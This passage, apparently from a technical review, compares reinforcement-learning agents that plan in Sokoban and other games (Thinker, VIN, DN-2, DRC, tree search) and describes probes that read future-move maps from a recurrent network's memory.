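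On each imagined step, the agent chooses a move and decides whether to reset the model to the present position. The agent must reset it after five imagined moves in a row, because the model may be unreliable further ahead. On the twentieth step, the agent plays its move in the real game.

On the small Sokoban level from the first section, the agent might imagine pushing the box down, see that it is stuck, and reset. It could then imagine going left, down, right, up and right. The compulsory reset would come one move before the solution, with the box directly above its target, so the agent would have to rely on the model's value estimate to recognise that the level was nearly solved. It would still have to use its 13 remaining imagined steps.

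The agent receives the game's usual reward for real steps and none for imagined ones. To keep the extra steps from shrinking later rewards, Chung and colleagues used a discount of γ^(1/K) per step. In Sokoban, where γ is 0.97 and K is 20, this is about 0.9985, which compounds to 0.97 over 20 steps. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the imagined and real moves together. The agent isn't told when to imagine a dead end, but doing so is worthwhile if it leads to a better real move.

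On every step, the agent receives a summary that helps it keep track of the search so far, including the average and best predicted return for each action and how often it has tried each one. It also receives suggestions from a *base policy*, a network trained to predict the agent's own real moves without any search. An agent with memory could learn to plan without the summary, but it learned more slowly. An agent with neither memory nor the summary failed to learn to plan, and so did an agent without the base policy and its value estimates.

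After 50 million frames of Sokoban, Thinker solved about 95% of levels, compared with 57% for the same learning algorithm in the ordinary game and 21% for MuZero. Thinker did much worse when its imagined moves were replaced with random ones, so the benefit came from which moves the agent chose to imagine and not just from the extra computation. Stages of 10 steps worked as well as stages of 20.

Thinker learned to search differently from hand-written Monte Carlo tree search, which returns to the root each time it adds a position. Thinker tended to follow one line of play until it went wrong, for instance when a box got stuck, and only then reset. With the same learned model, tree search needed 1,280 simulations to match Thinker's 20-step stages. The comparison somewhat favors Thinker, because its policy network also receives the model's hidden state, which may contain useful information that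 tree search does not use.

Chung and colleagues used the same settings for 57 Atari games, with a larger model. On a scale where 100% is human performance, Thinker's median score was 261%, compared with 102% for the same algorithm without the model and 160% for Thinker's own base policy. LASER, a stronger model-free agent, had a median of 431%. Results varied widely by game. In the shooting game Chopper Command, Thinker scored 843,973 and the algorithm without the model scored 1,046. In Ms. Pacman, where the character moves slowly and five imagined moves don't get it far, Thinker scored 4,206 and the algorithm without the model scored 7,118. In Asterix, the full agent scored about a third as much as its own base policy, so acting on the search lowered its score.

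Thinker learns its planning procedure almost completely. Its representation is partly learned and partly a hand-made table of returns and visits. The switch between planning and acting is entirely hand-written, so the agent always takes 19 imagined steps before each real one. The reset, the depth limit and the rule that every search starts from the present position are also fixed. The model is deterministic, so it may not suit games of chance. Training took about seven days on two graphics processors, compared with one day without the model.

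### When built-in structure helps

The usual argument for these designs is that the built-in structure means the network doesn't have to learn planning from scratch. Guez and colleagues tested this by training several of them alongside general-purpose networks. On 32-by-32 grid maps, the VIN solved 80% after a million steps, while an ordinary convolutional network solved 3%. After ten million steps, the VIN had reached 97% and the ordinary network 90%, with the DRC slightly ahead of both. Value iteration on a grid solves exactly this problem of finding a path across a visible map, and on this task the structure gave the VIN a large early advantage that mostly disappeared with more training.

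Sokoban gave a very different result:

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| VIN | 12% | 56% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| I2A, 15 imagined steps | 21% | 84% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| ResNet (a much deeper convolutional network) | 14% | 96% |

The VIN struggled in Sokoban because it plans with one value for each square of the map, but the value of standing on a square depends on where all the boxes are, and each push changes the map. ATreeC looks only a few moves ahead, while a level takes about 50. Neither network had even an early advantage over the ordinary one.

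Guez and colleagues did not use the inventors' own versions of these networks, and they had to adapt the VIN to a game it wasn't designed for. They attribute I2A's lower score partly to training its model alongside the agent instead of beforehand. But the ordinary network also did far better in their experiments than in Weber and colleagues', where even an enlarged one reached only 70%. Much of I2A's original lead may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

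Thinker shows that built-in structure can still help in Sokoban if it restricts the agent less. It solved 88% of levels after 20 million frames, more than four times as many as I2A. It mainly assumes that the game is predictable and that a few moves make a difference, which is true of Sokoban but not of the slower Atari games. The 20 million frames don't include imagined steps, so Thinker saves experience but uses a lot of computation.

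### Successors in 2026

Some researchers still build a classical algorithm into a network when they know the structure of the problem. *ViterbiPlanNet* (2026) predicts the sequence of steps in instructional videos using the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the most probable sequence of hidden states. It replaces each strict maximum with a smooth approximation, much as TreeQN does, so that gradients can pass through the algorithm. The probabilities that one action follows another come from a fixed graph supplied in advance, whereas a VIN can learn its transitions from data. The planning layer has no trainable weights, so training adjusts the network that scores how well each action fits the video.

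Other designs don't fix the number of imagined steps as Thinker did. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), this number can change at every real step, from zero up to a set maximum. At zero, the agent acts directly on what it observes. Otherwise, its policy and a learned world model alternate to produce a single imagined future, which the policy then uses to choose an action. The programmer still sets the maximum, but an easy move can take fewer imagined steps than a hard one.

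*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes an agent, tested in environments including Sokoban, that alternates between proposing an action and predicting the image that would follow. It bases each new proposal on the image it has just predicted, so it can plan several moves ahead. It can also return to an earlier plan and compare several futures before it acts. Thinker's agent could do the same, but it learned when to do so from reward alone. Here the researchers teach these forms of imagination through supervised fine-tuning, so the planning is learned but not emergent in Bush and colleagues' sense.

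## One network taught to think and then act

Weng and colleagues also relied on a teacher, but they aimed to do without a planning module. In their network, Developmental Network 2 (DN-2), planning and moving are both patterns of activity in the same neurons, and a teacher shows the network when to switch between them. DN-2 has no search procedure or separate simulator.

The planning results come from the patent application, whose status was "approval pending" in August 2022. Zheng's doctoral dissertation, *Optimality and Hierarchical Representation in Emergent Neural Turing Machines* (2018), sets out the network's learning rules in detail. The dissertation's table of contents lists skills and routes in a simulated maze, but no stage in which the agent plans or compares costs. *Emergent neural turing machine and its visual navigation* (Zheng, Wu and Weng, 2019), published in the journal *Neural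 Networks*, covers DN-2.

### How DN-2 learns

DN-2 has three zones. The sensory zone, X, holds the current input, such as signals from a camera or GPS. The motor zone, Z, holds the network's outputs, which can be movements or more abstract things such as the name of a route. The hidden zone, Y, connects the two. A teacher can set the activity in X and Z but not in Y.

Each hidden neuron stores a pattern and responds more strongly the better that pattern matches the current situation. Zheng calculates the response of neuron i by adding up to three similarities:

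$$r_i = \cos(x, w_i^{x}) + \cos(y, w_i^{y}) + \cos(z, w_i^{z})$$

Here x, y and z are the latest activity in the three zones, and each w is the pattern that the neuron has stored for that zone. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for patterns with nothing in common. A neuron can connect to one, two or all three zones, which gives seven types, and its formula includes only the terms for the zones it connects to. Neurons of the same type compete, and only the one with the strongest response fires.

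The winner then adjusts its stored pattern by *Hebbian learning*, a family of rules that strengthen connections between neurons that are active together. For the sensory part, the rule is

$$w_i^{x} \leftarrow \frac{m-1}{m}\,w_i^{x} + \frac{1}{m}\,x$$

where m is the number of times the neuron has won, counting this one. The stored pattern is therefore the average of all the inputs on which the neuron has won.

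Suppose three sensors detect obstacles ahead, to the left and to the right. A neuron connected to X and Z has stored the sensory pattern (1, 0, 0), which means an obstacle ahead, and the motor pattern for "avoid obstacle". The agent now meets obstacles ahead and to the left, so the input is (1, 1, 0), and "avoid obstacle" is active. The sensory match is 0.71 and the motor match is 1, so the neuron's response is 1.71 out of a possible 2. If this neuron wins for the third time, it keeps two-thirds of its old pattern and adds a third of the new one, so its sensory pattern becomes (1, 0.33, 0).

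If even the best response is below a threshold set by the programmer, DN-2 adds an unused neuron, which copies the new situation exactly. The example neuron's response of 1.71 would be enough if the threshold were 80% of a perfect match (1.6), but at 90% (1.8) DN-2 would add a new neuron. After a neuron has fired a certain number of times, it also cuts unreliable inputs, which are those that vary more than 1.5 times as much as its average input. A neuron that responds to road edges can therefore stop being affected by the shadows that sometimes fall near them.

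These rules build on lobe component analysis. According to Weng and Luciw (2009), each neuron in this method does its own learning without a separate learning network. Unlike most deep networks, DN-2 doesn't send errors backwards through its layers. It can store a new situation after seeing it once.

Motor neurons similarly learn which hidden neurons tend to fire just before them. They also compete, but only with neurons in their own part of the motor zone. Their activity feeds back into the hidden zone at the next update, so one output can lead to another even when the sensory input doesn't change. DN-2 uses this loop to plan while standing still.

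### From seven skills to a choice of route

The maze had up to nine by nine blocks. The agent moved one pixel at a time, turned ten degrees at a time, and detected walls and obstacles along seven lines of sight. A simulated GPS indicated left, right or forward but didn't register obstacles. Weng and colleagues divided the motor zone into seven smaller zones:

| Motor zone | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Action | Forward, left, right, stop |
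| Skill | Eight, one for each kind of situation |
| Route | Route 1, route 2, go back |
| Cost of route 1 | 0 to 13, none |
| Cost of route 2 | 0 to 13, none |
| Comparison | Less, equal, more, none |
| Plan | Think, speak |

The "think" neuron means the agent is planning, and the "speak" neuron means it has finished and is announcing its choice. Both learn and compete by the same rules as the "left" and "stop" neurons.

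The rule-based teacher began with seven skills, including moving forward, getting round an obstacle, passing through a narrow gap and turning where the GPS indicated. At every step, it set the correct action and the neuron for the skill. The mazes varied at random, except for the blocks that mattered to the skill.

The agent next had two routes to the same destination, one with five subtasks and the other with three. The teacher now set only the route neuron and the running cost, which rose by one whenever the agent entered a new block. The network had to produce the skills and actions itself by chaining what it had learned in other mazes.

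When the agent arrived, the teacher replaced its view with a neutral background, set the action to "stop" and turned on "think". It then went through the skills the agent had used on the way, pairing each with the final cost of the route. This trained the network to reproduce a route and its cost without moving.

In the third stage, the teacher went through all 169 pairs of costs from 1 to 13. For each pair, it set the result of the comparison while "think" was active, then the route to choose while "speak" was active.

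For the test, the teacher led the agent back to the start and turned on the two route neurons and the "think" neuron. From then on, the network ran on its own outputs. If the lessons had worked, the routes would activate their costs, the costs would activate a comparison, and the comparison would activate "speak" and one of the routes. Once "speak" fired more strongly than "think", the agent got its view of the maze back and set off.

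The printed pseudocode differs from this description in two places. Algorithm 4, which trains the agent to compare routes, selects route 1 whenever its cost is greater than or equal to that of route 2. If route 1 cost 9 and route 2 cost 6, the agent would learn to take route 1, but according to the text it should choose the lower-cost route. Algorithm 5, which gives the test, keeps the agent planning while "think" is *not* winning, but in the text the agent plans until "speak" wins. Both may be misprints, but the results table can't confirm this because it doesn't include the route each agent took.

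### Results for 15 agents

Weng and colleagues trained 15 agents and added different amounts of noise to the GPS and the other sensors:

| Agents that succeeded, out of 15 | 0% noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1, chaining skills | 15 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Route 1, blurred GPS | 15 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Route 2, chaining skills | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Route 2, blurred GPS | 15 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
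| Planning | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

The totals and success rates printed under these figures contain errors. The 20% column adds up to 30 successes out of 75, but the printed total is 32. The printed rate of 41.3% matches neither number, since 30 out of 75 is 40% and 32 out of 75 is 42.7%. At 10% noise, the total of 55 is right, but the rate should be 73.3%, not 74.6%. These errors don't change the overall pattern, but they suggest that nobody checked the table carefully.

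The number of agents that planned successfully dropped sharply as noise increased, probably mostly because fewer had learned the earlier lessons. Only agents that had learned both routes went on to the planning test. At 10% noise, ten agents learned to chain the skills for route 1, the harder route, and ten planned successfully. At 20%, only two learned route 1, so there were almost no agents left to test.

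The perfect scores at low noise show that the training was reliable, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it would work for other decisions, because every agent faced the same choice between the same two routes.

Weng and colleagues also tested DN-2 outdoors, where it made nine errors in 1,155 steps. In the set-up Zheng describes, a phone with a pair of cameras gave walking directions around a university campus, along paths the network had not learned. This is a much more realistic test of DN-2's vision, but it scored individual directions such as "slightly left" or "stop", and the network did not have to choose between routes.

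### What the optimality theorem covers

Weng and colleagues take the maze results as confirmation that DN-2, with enough resources, learns a *finite automaton* without error. A finite automaton is in effect a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. For example, if the current state is "moving forward" and the GPS input is "left", the next state might be "turn left".

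The proof for DN-1, the earlier version of the network, is simple in outline. If there are enough neurons, each hidden neuron can store one entry of the table, so the network needs to see each entry only once. In *A Model for Auto-Programming for General Purposes* (2018), Weng extends the theory to argue that a Developmental Network can learn a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. *Conscious Intelligence Requires Lifelong Autonomous Programming For General Purposes* (2020) uses the same line of proof but focuses on DN-1 and sets DN-2 aside. Planning remained part of the programme, and Weng lists a 2022 tutorial on Developmental Networks with "Planning and Thinking" in its title.

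When neurons run short, different situations have to share them, and errors become possible. The claim for DN-2 is then one of *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights that make the observed data most probable. In slightly simplified notation, Zheng's theorem is

$$\theta(t+1) = \arg\max_{\theta} f\left(x(t), z(t) \mid X_0^{t}, Z_0^{t}, C\right)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, and X and Z with their indices are everything that has passed through the sensory and motor zones so far. C stands for three conditions. The network learns one step at a time without storing its training data, the teacher can set only the sensory and motor zones, and hand-picked limits such as the maximum number of neurons stay fixed. The averaging in the Hebbian rule gives an idea of why such a result might hold. If measurements scatter around a true value in a bell curve, their average is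 the maximum-likelihood estimate of that value.

The formula contains no reward and nothing that favours a lower-cost route. A cost is one more pattern in the motor zone. "Optimal" here means that the network fits what it was taught as well as its limits allow, whether or not the teaching was good. If the teacher followed Algorithm 4 as printed, a network that learned optimally would always choose the higher-cost route.

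Zheng acknowledges this dependence on the teacher, writing that nothing guarantees an optimal teaching schedule and that a teacher who starts with a complex task may leave the learner without the simple skills it needs. The theorem is therefore relevant to whether DN-2 can learn a planning lesson, but it has almost no bearing on whether the resulting plans are good.

### How much of the planning is learned

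DN-2 uses one mechanism for planning and acting. The route neuron that wins while the agent stands still also guides the agent through the maze, so no information has to be translated between a planner and a controller. This answers the complaint about mismatched representations, at least on a small scale.

DN-2 also largely learns when to switch from planning to acting. Unlike Thinker, which plans for a fixed number of imagined steps, DN-2 stops planning when its own activity makes "speak" win. Hand-written code in the test program still carries out the switch. It checks which neuron is winning, restores the agent's view of the maze and keeps the chosen route neuron active during the journey.

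The teacher turned "think" on, showed the network what to go through while thinking, and set "speak" at the right moment in every lesson. The network did not have to discover that thinking before moving was useful, as it would if it learned to plan from reward alone. DN-2's planning is therefore not emergent by Bush and colleagues' definition.

The programmer also decided what the network could plan about. Each route needs its own cost zone, so the programmer would have to build a third zone to compare three routes at once, and no route could cost more than 13. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, Weng criticised symbolic AI because programmers must link each symbol to its object by hand, and described the full version of the Developmental Network as free of symbols. That description fits the hidden zone, where nobody assigns meanings to neurons, but it is harder to accept for the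 maze agent's motor zone, where one neuron means "cost 7" because the programmer gave it that meaning. The labels do let anyone see what the agent is considering by checking which motor neurons are active.

The most serious limitation is that the agent had little to work out. It had already travelled both routes, the teacher had labelled each with its final cost, and the lessons had covered every pair of costs from 1 to 13. A program with two stored numbers and a rule for comparing them would make the same choice. Weng and colleagues describe a way for the network to fill in missing information, but when several remembered situations fit what the network can sense, it picks the one it has experienced most often.

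A more demanding test would offer the agent a third route that uses only skills it already has, without telling it how many blocks the route requires. To choose well, the agent would have to simulate the route before moving and count the blocks itself.

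## A general recurrent network that learns to plan from reward

DN-2 learned from a teacher when to think. Guez and colleagues gave their agent no teacher, world model or search procedure. They trained a general-purpose network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), on reward alone and tested whether it would learn to behave like a planner.

### A memory laid out like the board

The DRC is a *recurrent* network, meaning it carries a memory from one step to the next. Its building block, the ConvLSTM, adapts an older recurrent layer called an LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM has *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory it keeps and how much new content it adds. Instead of storing its memory as one flat list, as an ordinary LSTM does, a ConvLSTM stores a separate set of numbers for each position on a grid and updates them with convolutions, the same sliding filters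 that a VIN uses.

In the Sokoban version, each layer has 32 memory numbers for each of the board's 100 squares. The filters cover three squares by three, so a square's new memory depends mainly on that square and its eight neighbours. In simplified notation, the update is

$$c' = a \odot c + b \odot u, \qquad h' = o \odot \tanh(c')$$

where c is the old memory, u is the proposed new content, c' is the new memory and h' is the layer's output. The gates are a, b and o, the symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number, and tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. The layer computes the gates and u from the encoded image of the board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. Suppose one memory number is 0.8, the gates are a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and o = 1, and the proposed content is −0.4. The new memory is 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52, and the output is 0.48.

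A DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move:

$$s_t = \underbrace{f_\theta(f_\theta(\dots f_\theta}_{N\text{ times}}(s_{t-1}, i_t)\dots, i_t), i_t)$$

Here s holds the memories and outputs of all the layers, i_t is the encoded image at step t, and f_θ is one pass through the stack, called a tick. Each layer has its own weights, which are reused at every tick. DRC(3,3) therefore applies nine layers of computation before each move. The memory also carries over to the next step, so the network can continue from where it left off.

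The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick. Each layer also computes its average and maximum activity over the whole board and sends both to every square, so information from distant squares doesn't have to travel one square at a time. Without these averages and maximums, the DRC learned more slowly at first but reached the same final score. After the last tick, a small ordinary network turns the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of the current state's value.

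### Training without a planning signal

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with an *actor-critic* method, in which the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. After each action a_t, the method changes the policy's weights in proportion to

$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

where g_t is the return that followed, v_t is the return the critic had predicted, and the last part is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more likely. If the critic predicted 6 and the agent got 9, the action becomes more likely next time. If the agent got 2, it becomes less likely. Two hundred copies of the agent played at once to supply the experience.

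The discount factor was 0.97, so the reward of 10 for finishing a level was worth about 2.2 to an agent 50 steps from the end. This was far more than the 0.01 penalty for each step, and an agent that pushed a box into a corner lost the whole reward. The training signal contained nothing about routes, simulated moves or comparing alternatives, so any planning that arises is emergent in Bush and colleagues' sense.

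### The comparison with other networks

After a billion steps of training on 900,000 levels, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test levels. The ResNet came closest with 96%. I2A, the best of the networks structured like a planner, solved 84%, and a flat LSTM with three layers and three repeats solved 74%. The DRC also learned faster, solving 80% after 20 million steps, when none of the others had passed 25%.

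"Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning" had reported about 90% for I2A, probably in part because I2A received new levels throughout training and so could not overfit to a fixed set.

On the 32-by-32 grid maps, which suit the VIN's design, the DRC solved only 30% after a million steps, compared with 80% for the VIN, but it finished slightly ahead, at 99% to the VIN's 97%. In Boxworld, a game in which opening the wrong box can waste a key and make the goal unreachable, the DRC solved about 80% of levels after 200 million steps, compared with about 50% for the best ResNet.

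In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reproduced the main result. After a billion steps, their DRC(3,3) solved 99.2% of test levels and their ResNet solved 95.4%. After two billion, the scores were 99.3% and 97.9%. The gap narrowed mainly because the DRC had almost no room left to improve. On a harder set that neither network had trained on, the DRC solved 76.6% and the ResNet 59.4%, so the standard test understates the difference between them.

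The replication also corrected the reported sizes of the two networks. Guez and colleagues had listed about 2 million trainable weights for the DRC and 52.6 million for the ResNet. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 1.29 million and 3.07 million in their versions, and the original team confirmed that some of the published counts were typographical errors. The DRC is still the smaller network, but by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 26.

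### How general is the network?

The DRC's built-in assumptions appear to matter a great deal, although Guez and colleagues describe them as weak and common. The flat LSTM had the same training and could also carry information between steps, yet it failed on 26% of levels, compared with 1% for the DRC. The flat LSTM compresses the whole board into 200 numbers before passing it to the memory. The DRC keeps the memory for each square at that square and uses one shared rule to update every square from its surroundings.

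This is close to what a VIN does in a sweep of value iteration. A VIN must store values and take the maximum over actions, whereas the DRC learns what its numbers represent and how to combine them. But both networks are built on the assumption that what happens on a square depends mostly on nearby squares, which is true of Sokoban. Chung and colleagues attribute the DRC's lead over other agents to a "well-suited prior for the game".

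Two other results support their reading. Hamrick and colleagues used a DRC(3,1) instead of the usual ResNet as the world model of their MuZero agent for Sokoban, so the architecture evidently suits predicting the game's mechanics as well as choosing moves. Guez and colleagues also tested DRC(3,3) on five Atari games, where the screen is not a grid of squares. It clearly beat the flat LSTMs in only two and roughly matched them in the other three. They trained the DRC only twice on each game, so these results are much less certain than those for Sokoban.

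Still, a spatial layout can't be the whole explanation. The ResNet and the ordinary convolutional network have one too, but they lack memory between steps. The balance between layers and repeats also matters. A single layer repeated nine times did worse than DRC(3,3), while nine different layers without repeats learned more slowly at first but reached a similar score.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) tested depth more systematically by holding computation fixed, so deeper networks had to be narrower. After 50 million steps, ConvLSTM agents on the smallest compute budget solved 86.0% of levels with one layer, 92.7% with four and 79.0% with sixteen. On a larger budget, a wide one-layer network solved 93.2%. An agent that keeps its memory between moves apparently doesn't need a deep stack within each move, at least for ordinary levels.

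### Later agents on ordinary levels

Thinker needs less experience than the DRC if its imagined moves aren't counted. After 20 million steps, Thinker reached 88% and the DRC 80%, but after 50 million steps they were at 95% and 93%. On these levels, explicit imagination sped up learning but gave only a small advantage later.

*Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025) describes a stack of policies that plans through intermediate goals. It solved 13% of unseen levels with a single call to its top policy, with solutions averaging 65 steps. With one call for each possible final position of the player, it solved 46%. These scores are far below the DRC's, though this agent produces a whole plan before moving, which is harder than choosing one move at a time.

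Language models have struggled even with simplified versions of the game. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, found that reasoning models consistently did worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports success rates of 34% for GPT-5 and 76% for Gemini 3 Flash on levels built as corridors. Newer models may do better. Unlike the DRC, these models hadn't practised Sokoban for a billion steps, so the results don't show that the DRC's architecture is better at planning in general.

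### Tree search on the hardest levels

Guez and colleagues used their own networks to select harder puzzles. They first trained a small DRC(1,1) whose memory they wiped at every step. It solved about 95% of ordinary levels, and new levels that it failed ten times in a row became the *medium* set. They then trained a DRC(3,3) on ordinary and medium levels until it solved about 85%. The *hard* set consists of 3,332 further levels that this second network failed ten times.

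A DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hard set in under 48 minutes of evaluation. Levin Tree Search, a hand-coded search algorithm, solved 94% when guided by a DRC(1,1), but took ten hours.

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) introduced this search. It examines positions in order of d/π, where d is the number of moves needed to reach a position and π is the probability that the policy would make exactly those moves. Positions that are close and that the policy favours therefore come first. The search reaches a solution after examining at most

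$$1 + \frac{d}{\pi}$$

positions. The small level from the first section has a six-move solution. If the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, π is 0.9⁶ = 0.53 and the search examines at most 12 positions. If it gives each correct move only 0.5, the limit is 385. For a solution of 50 moves, even a policy with 0.9 on every correct move may need about 9,700. A good network makes the search much cheaper, but the cost still rises steeply with the length of the solution.

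The comparison favors the search, which uses the exact rules of the game and can discard a failed line of moves. The DRC never receives those rules and has to make its moves in the actual game, where one bad push may lose the level. The hard set also consists entirely of levels that a similar network had failed. The DRC's 80% is impressive under those conditions, but the network, which was trained without search, still missed many solutions that an explicit search could find.

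The method in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) was later the first published one to solve the entire hard set. It kept the search but replaced the neural network with much simpler *context models*. Each context model takes as input a small patch of the board near the player, or the previous move, and gives every possible move a probability. The program multiplies these probabilities, so a single model can nearly rule out a bad move by giving it a very low probability.

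| Method | Training levels | Hard levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(9,1), no search | 450,000 | 80% |
| Levin Tree Search with DRC(1,1) | 450,000 | 94% |
| ExPoSe, which updates its network during the search | 1,350,000 | 97.3% |
| Levin Tree Search with context models | 50,000 | 100% |

The last method needed 3.3 seconds per level on average, without a graphics processor. It examined about 48,000 positions per level, so much of its success clearly came from the search. A search is therefore the better choice for anyone who only wants to solve Sokoban levels. The DRC is interesting because nobody wrote a search for it.

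### Extra time to think

A planner should do better when it has longer to plan. To test whether the DRC does, Guez and colleagues made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The image didn't change during these steps, but the networks kept updating their memory. Across five networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, the extra steps raised the success rate by about 5%. A flat LSTM showed no such gain. A ResNet can't benefit because it has no memory, so it computes the same output each time it receives the same image.

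Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same effect, with six thinking steps giving a gain of 4.7%. Performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Levin Tree Search can find more solutions when given hours of computing, whereas the DRC gets almost all the benefit of extra time within a few steps.

The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. The DRC solved some levels only with thinking steps. Without them, it pushed its first box on those levels onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the rest of the solution. Taufeeque and colleagues think the DRC also gains thinking time in normal play by walking in circles before it pushes a box, and that forced idle steps partly replace this circling.

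The gain seems unlikely to come just from giving the network time to take in the whole board. Each layer passes information one square further, and DRC(3,3) applies nine layers per step, so information can cross the 8-by-8 playing area before the first move even without the shortcut. Tracing a winding route of 30 squares one square at a time would take about four steps, which better fits the larger gains on long solutions.

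The flat LSTM is also a weaker control than it appears, because it solved far fewer levels to begin with and so may have had no useful computation to extend. The medium levels are ones that a network without memory had failed to solve, which probably makes them better than most levels at revealing a benefit from continued computation.

Learned heuristics, which Bush and colleagues raised as an objection, remain a possible explanation. For example, the network might estimate how dangerous it is to push a box onto each square, and repeatedly correct each estimate as the ones around it change. Extra ticks would improve the estimates and prevent bad pushes, but the network would never represent a sequence of future moves. This process could still count as planning under some definitions. Value iteration also refines numbers on a map, and most researchers call it a planning algorithm, but a network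 that only refined such estimates would not meet Bush and colleagues' definition.

The results also don't show that the DRC runs anything like a conventional search. Taufeeque and colleagues compared how many thinking steps the DRC needed with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examined, and found no correlation. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. A different kind of search or gradual repairs to a single plan could produce the same behaviour. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires examining the DRC's activations, where both teams found information about future moves that influences what the agent does.

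## Finding the plan in the network's hidden state

Researchers have to guess what form a plan might take before they can look for it in the DRC's activations. Bush and colleagues started with concepts they expected a Sokoban planner to need, and tested whether simple classifiers could read them from the network. They then watched how the decoded plan formed, and finally changed it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. These three steps roughly match the three parts of their definition of planning: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them.

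Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on reward alone for 250 million steps, a quarter as many as Guez and colleagues used, and it solved 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels. The DRC's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer, so Bush and colleagues expected the network to plan square by square and store information about each square at the matching position.

### Two maps of the future

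Only the agent and the boxes move in Sokoban, and the method uses one concept for each. *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next enter a square. *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square. Each concept labels every square "up", "down", "left", "right", or "never". "Never" means the event won't happen again before the episode ends.

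The six-move solution to the small level from the first section gives the two maps below. In the left-hand map, an arrow shows which way the agent will be moving when it next enters the square. In the right-hand map, an arrow shows which way a box will leave the square. A dash means that the agent will never enter the square (left) or that no box will ever leave it (right).

```
Agent    Box
#####    #####
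#←↑→#    #---#
#↓→↓#    #-→↓#
##--#    ##--#
#####    #####
```

The box map shows the box's whole route, right and then down. Both maps change as the agent moves. After the agent's first step left, the arrow in the top left square becomes a dash, because the agent won't return there.

The labels describe what this agent goes on to do, including its mistakes. If it made the careless push, the box's starting square would have a down arrow. Researchers can therefore fill in the maps only after an episode has ended, and a network that contains this information during the episode has a forecast of its own behaviour.

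The maps leave out the order of events. The agent starts in the top middle square, and the squares on both sides of it have arrows pointing away from it, but nothing in the agent's map shows whether it will go left or right first. Bush and colleagues tested whether the network instead stores an ordered list of its next moves. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead, and these did only modestly better than probes on the raw board. The DRC therefore seems to hold its plan as a map rather than a list, at least in any form a linear probe can read. This doesn't quite fit their own definition of a plan as a sequence of actions, since the agent still has to work out the order as it goes.

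### Reading the maps from the memory

A linear probe multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight and adds up the results, once for each label:

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here g is the list of memory numbers, w_k is the list of weights for label k, and the probe picks the label with the highest score. Suppose a square had only two memory numbers, 0.5 and −0.6, and the weights were (1, −1) for "right" and (−1, 0.5) for "never". The scores would be 1.1 and −0.8, so the probe would pick "right".

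Each of the main probes takes as input the 32 numbers stored at one square in one layer. It has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself. Bush and colleagues also trained probes that take a three-by-three patch of squares as input. They trained every probe five times from different starting weights, using about 107,000 steps of recorded play for training and 26,000 steps from other levels for testing.

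Most squares have the label "never", which makes plain accuracy misleading. A probe that gave this label to nearly every square would be right more than nine times out of ten for box pushes and would reveal nothing about the plan. Bush and colleagues instead calculated an F1 score for each label:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the label "up", the precision P is the share of squares the probe marked "up" that were truly "up", and the recall R is the share of true "up" squares that the probe marked "up". The *macro F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five labels, so the four rare directions count as much as "never".

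Some of the future is visible on the board itself. The agent never enters a wall, for example, and a box already on a target will often stay there. To find out how much a probe could learn this way, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the raw observation, which gives each square's contents as one of seven types. Averaging their scores for the five labels gives:

| Macro F1 | One square, memory | One square, raw board | 3-by-3 patch, memory | 3-by-3 patch, raw board |
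|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The ranges cover the three layers. Without the baseline, a high score could mean that the labels are easy to guess. The large gap shows that the network has added information that a linear probe can't get from the same squares of the board. The gap doesn't show that the network uses this information, so the method needs a third step.

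Adding the neighbouring squares to the input roughly doubled the baseline's score but barely helped the probes on the memory. The information about a square is therefore mostly stored at that square, as Bush and colleagues had guessed. The scores also changed little when they simplified the labels to whether the agent would enter a square or whether a box would leave it, so the network evidently represents the directions of these moves as well as the squares.

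### Watching a plan form

When Bush and colleagues applied the one-square probes to the entire board, the arrows tended to join into paths, with box arrows leading from particular boxes to particular targets. The decoded plans often contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but the boxes' routes had fewer mistakes than the agent's own path. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network first plans where the boxes should go and then how the agent will get around them.

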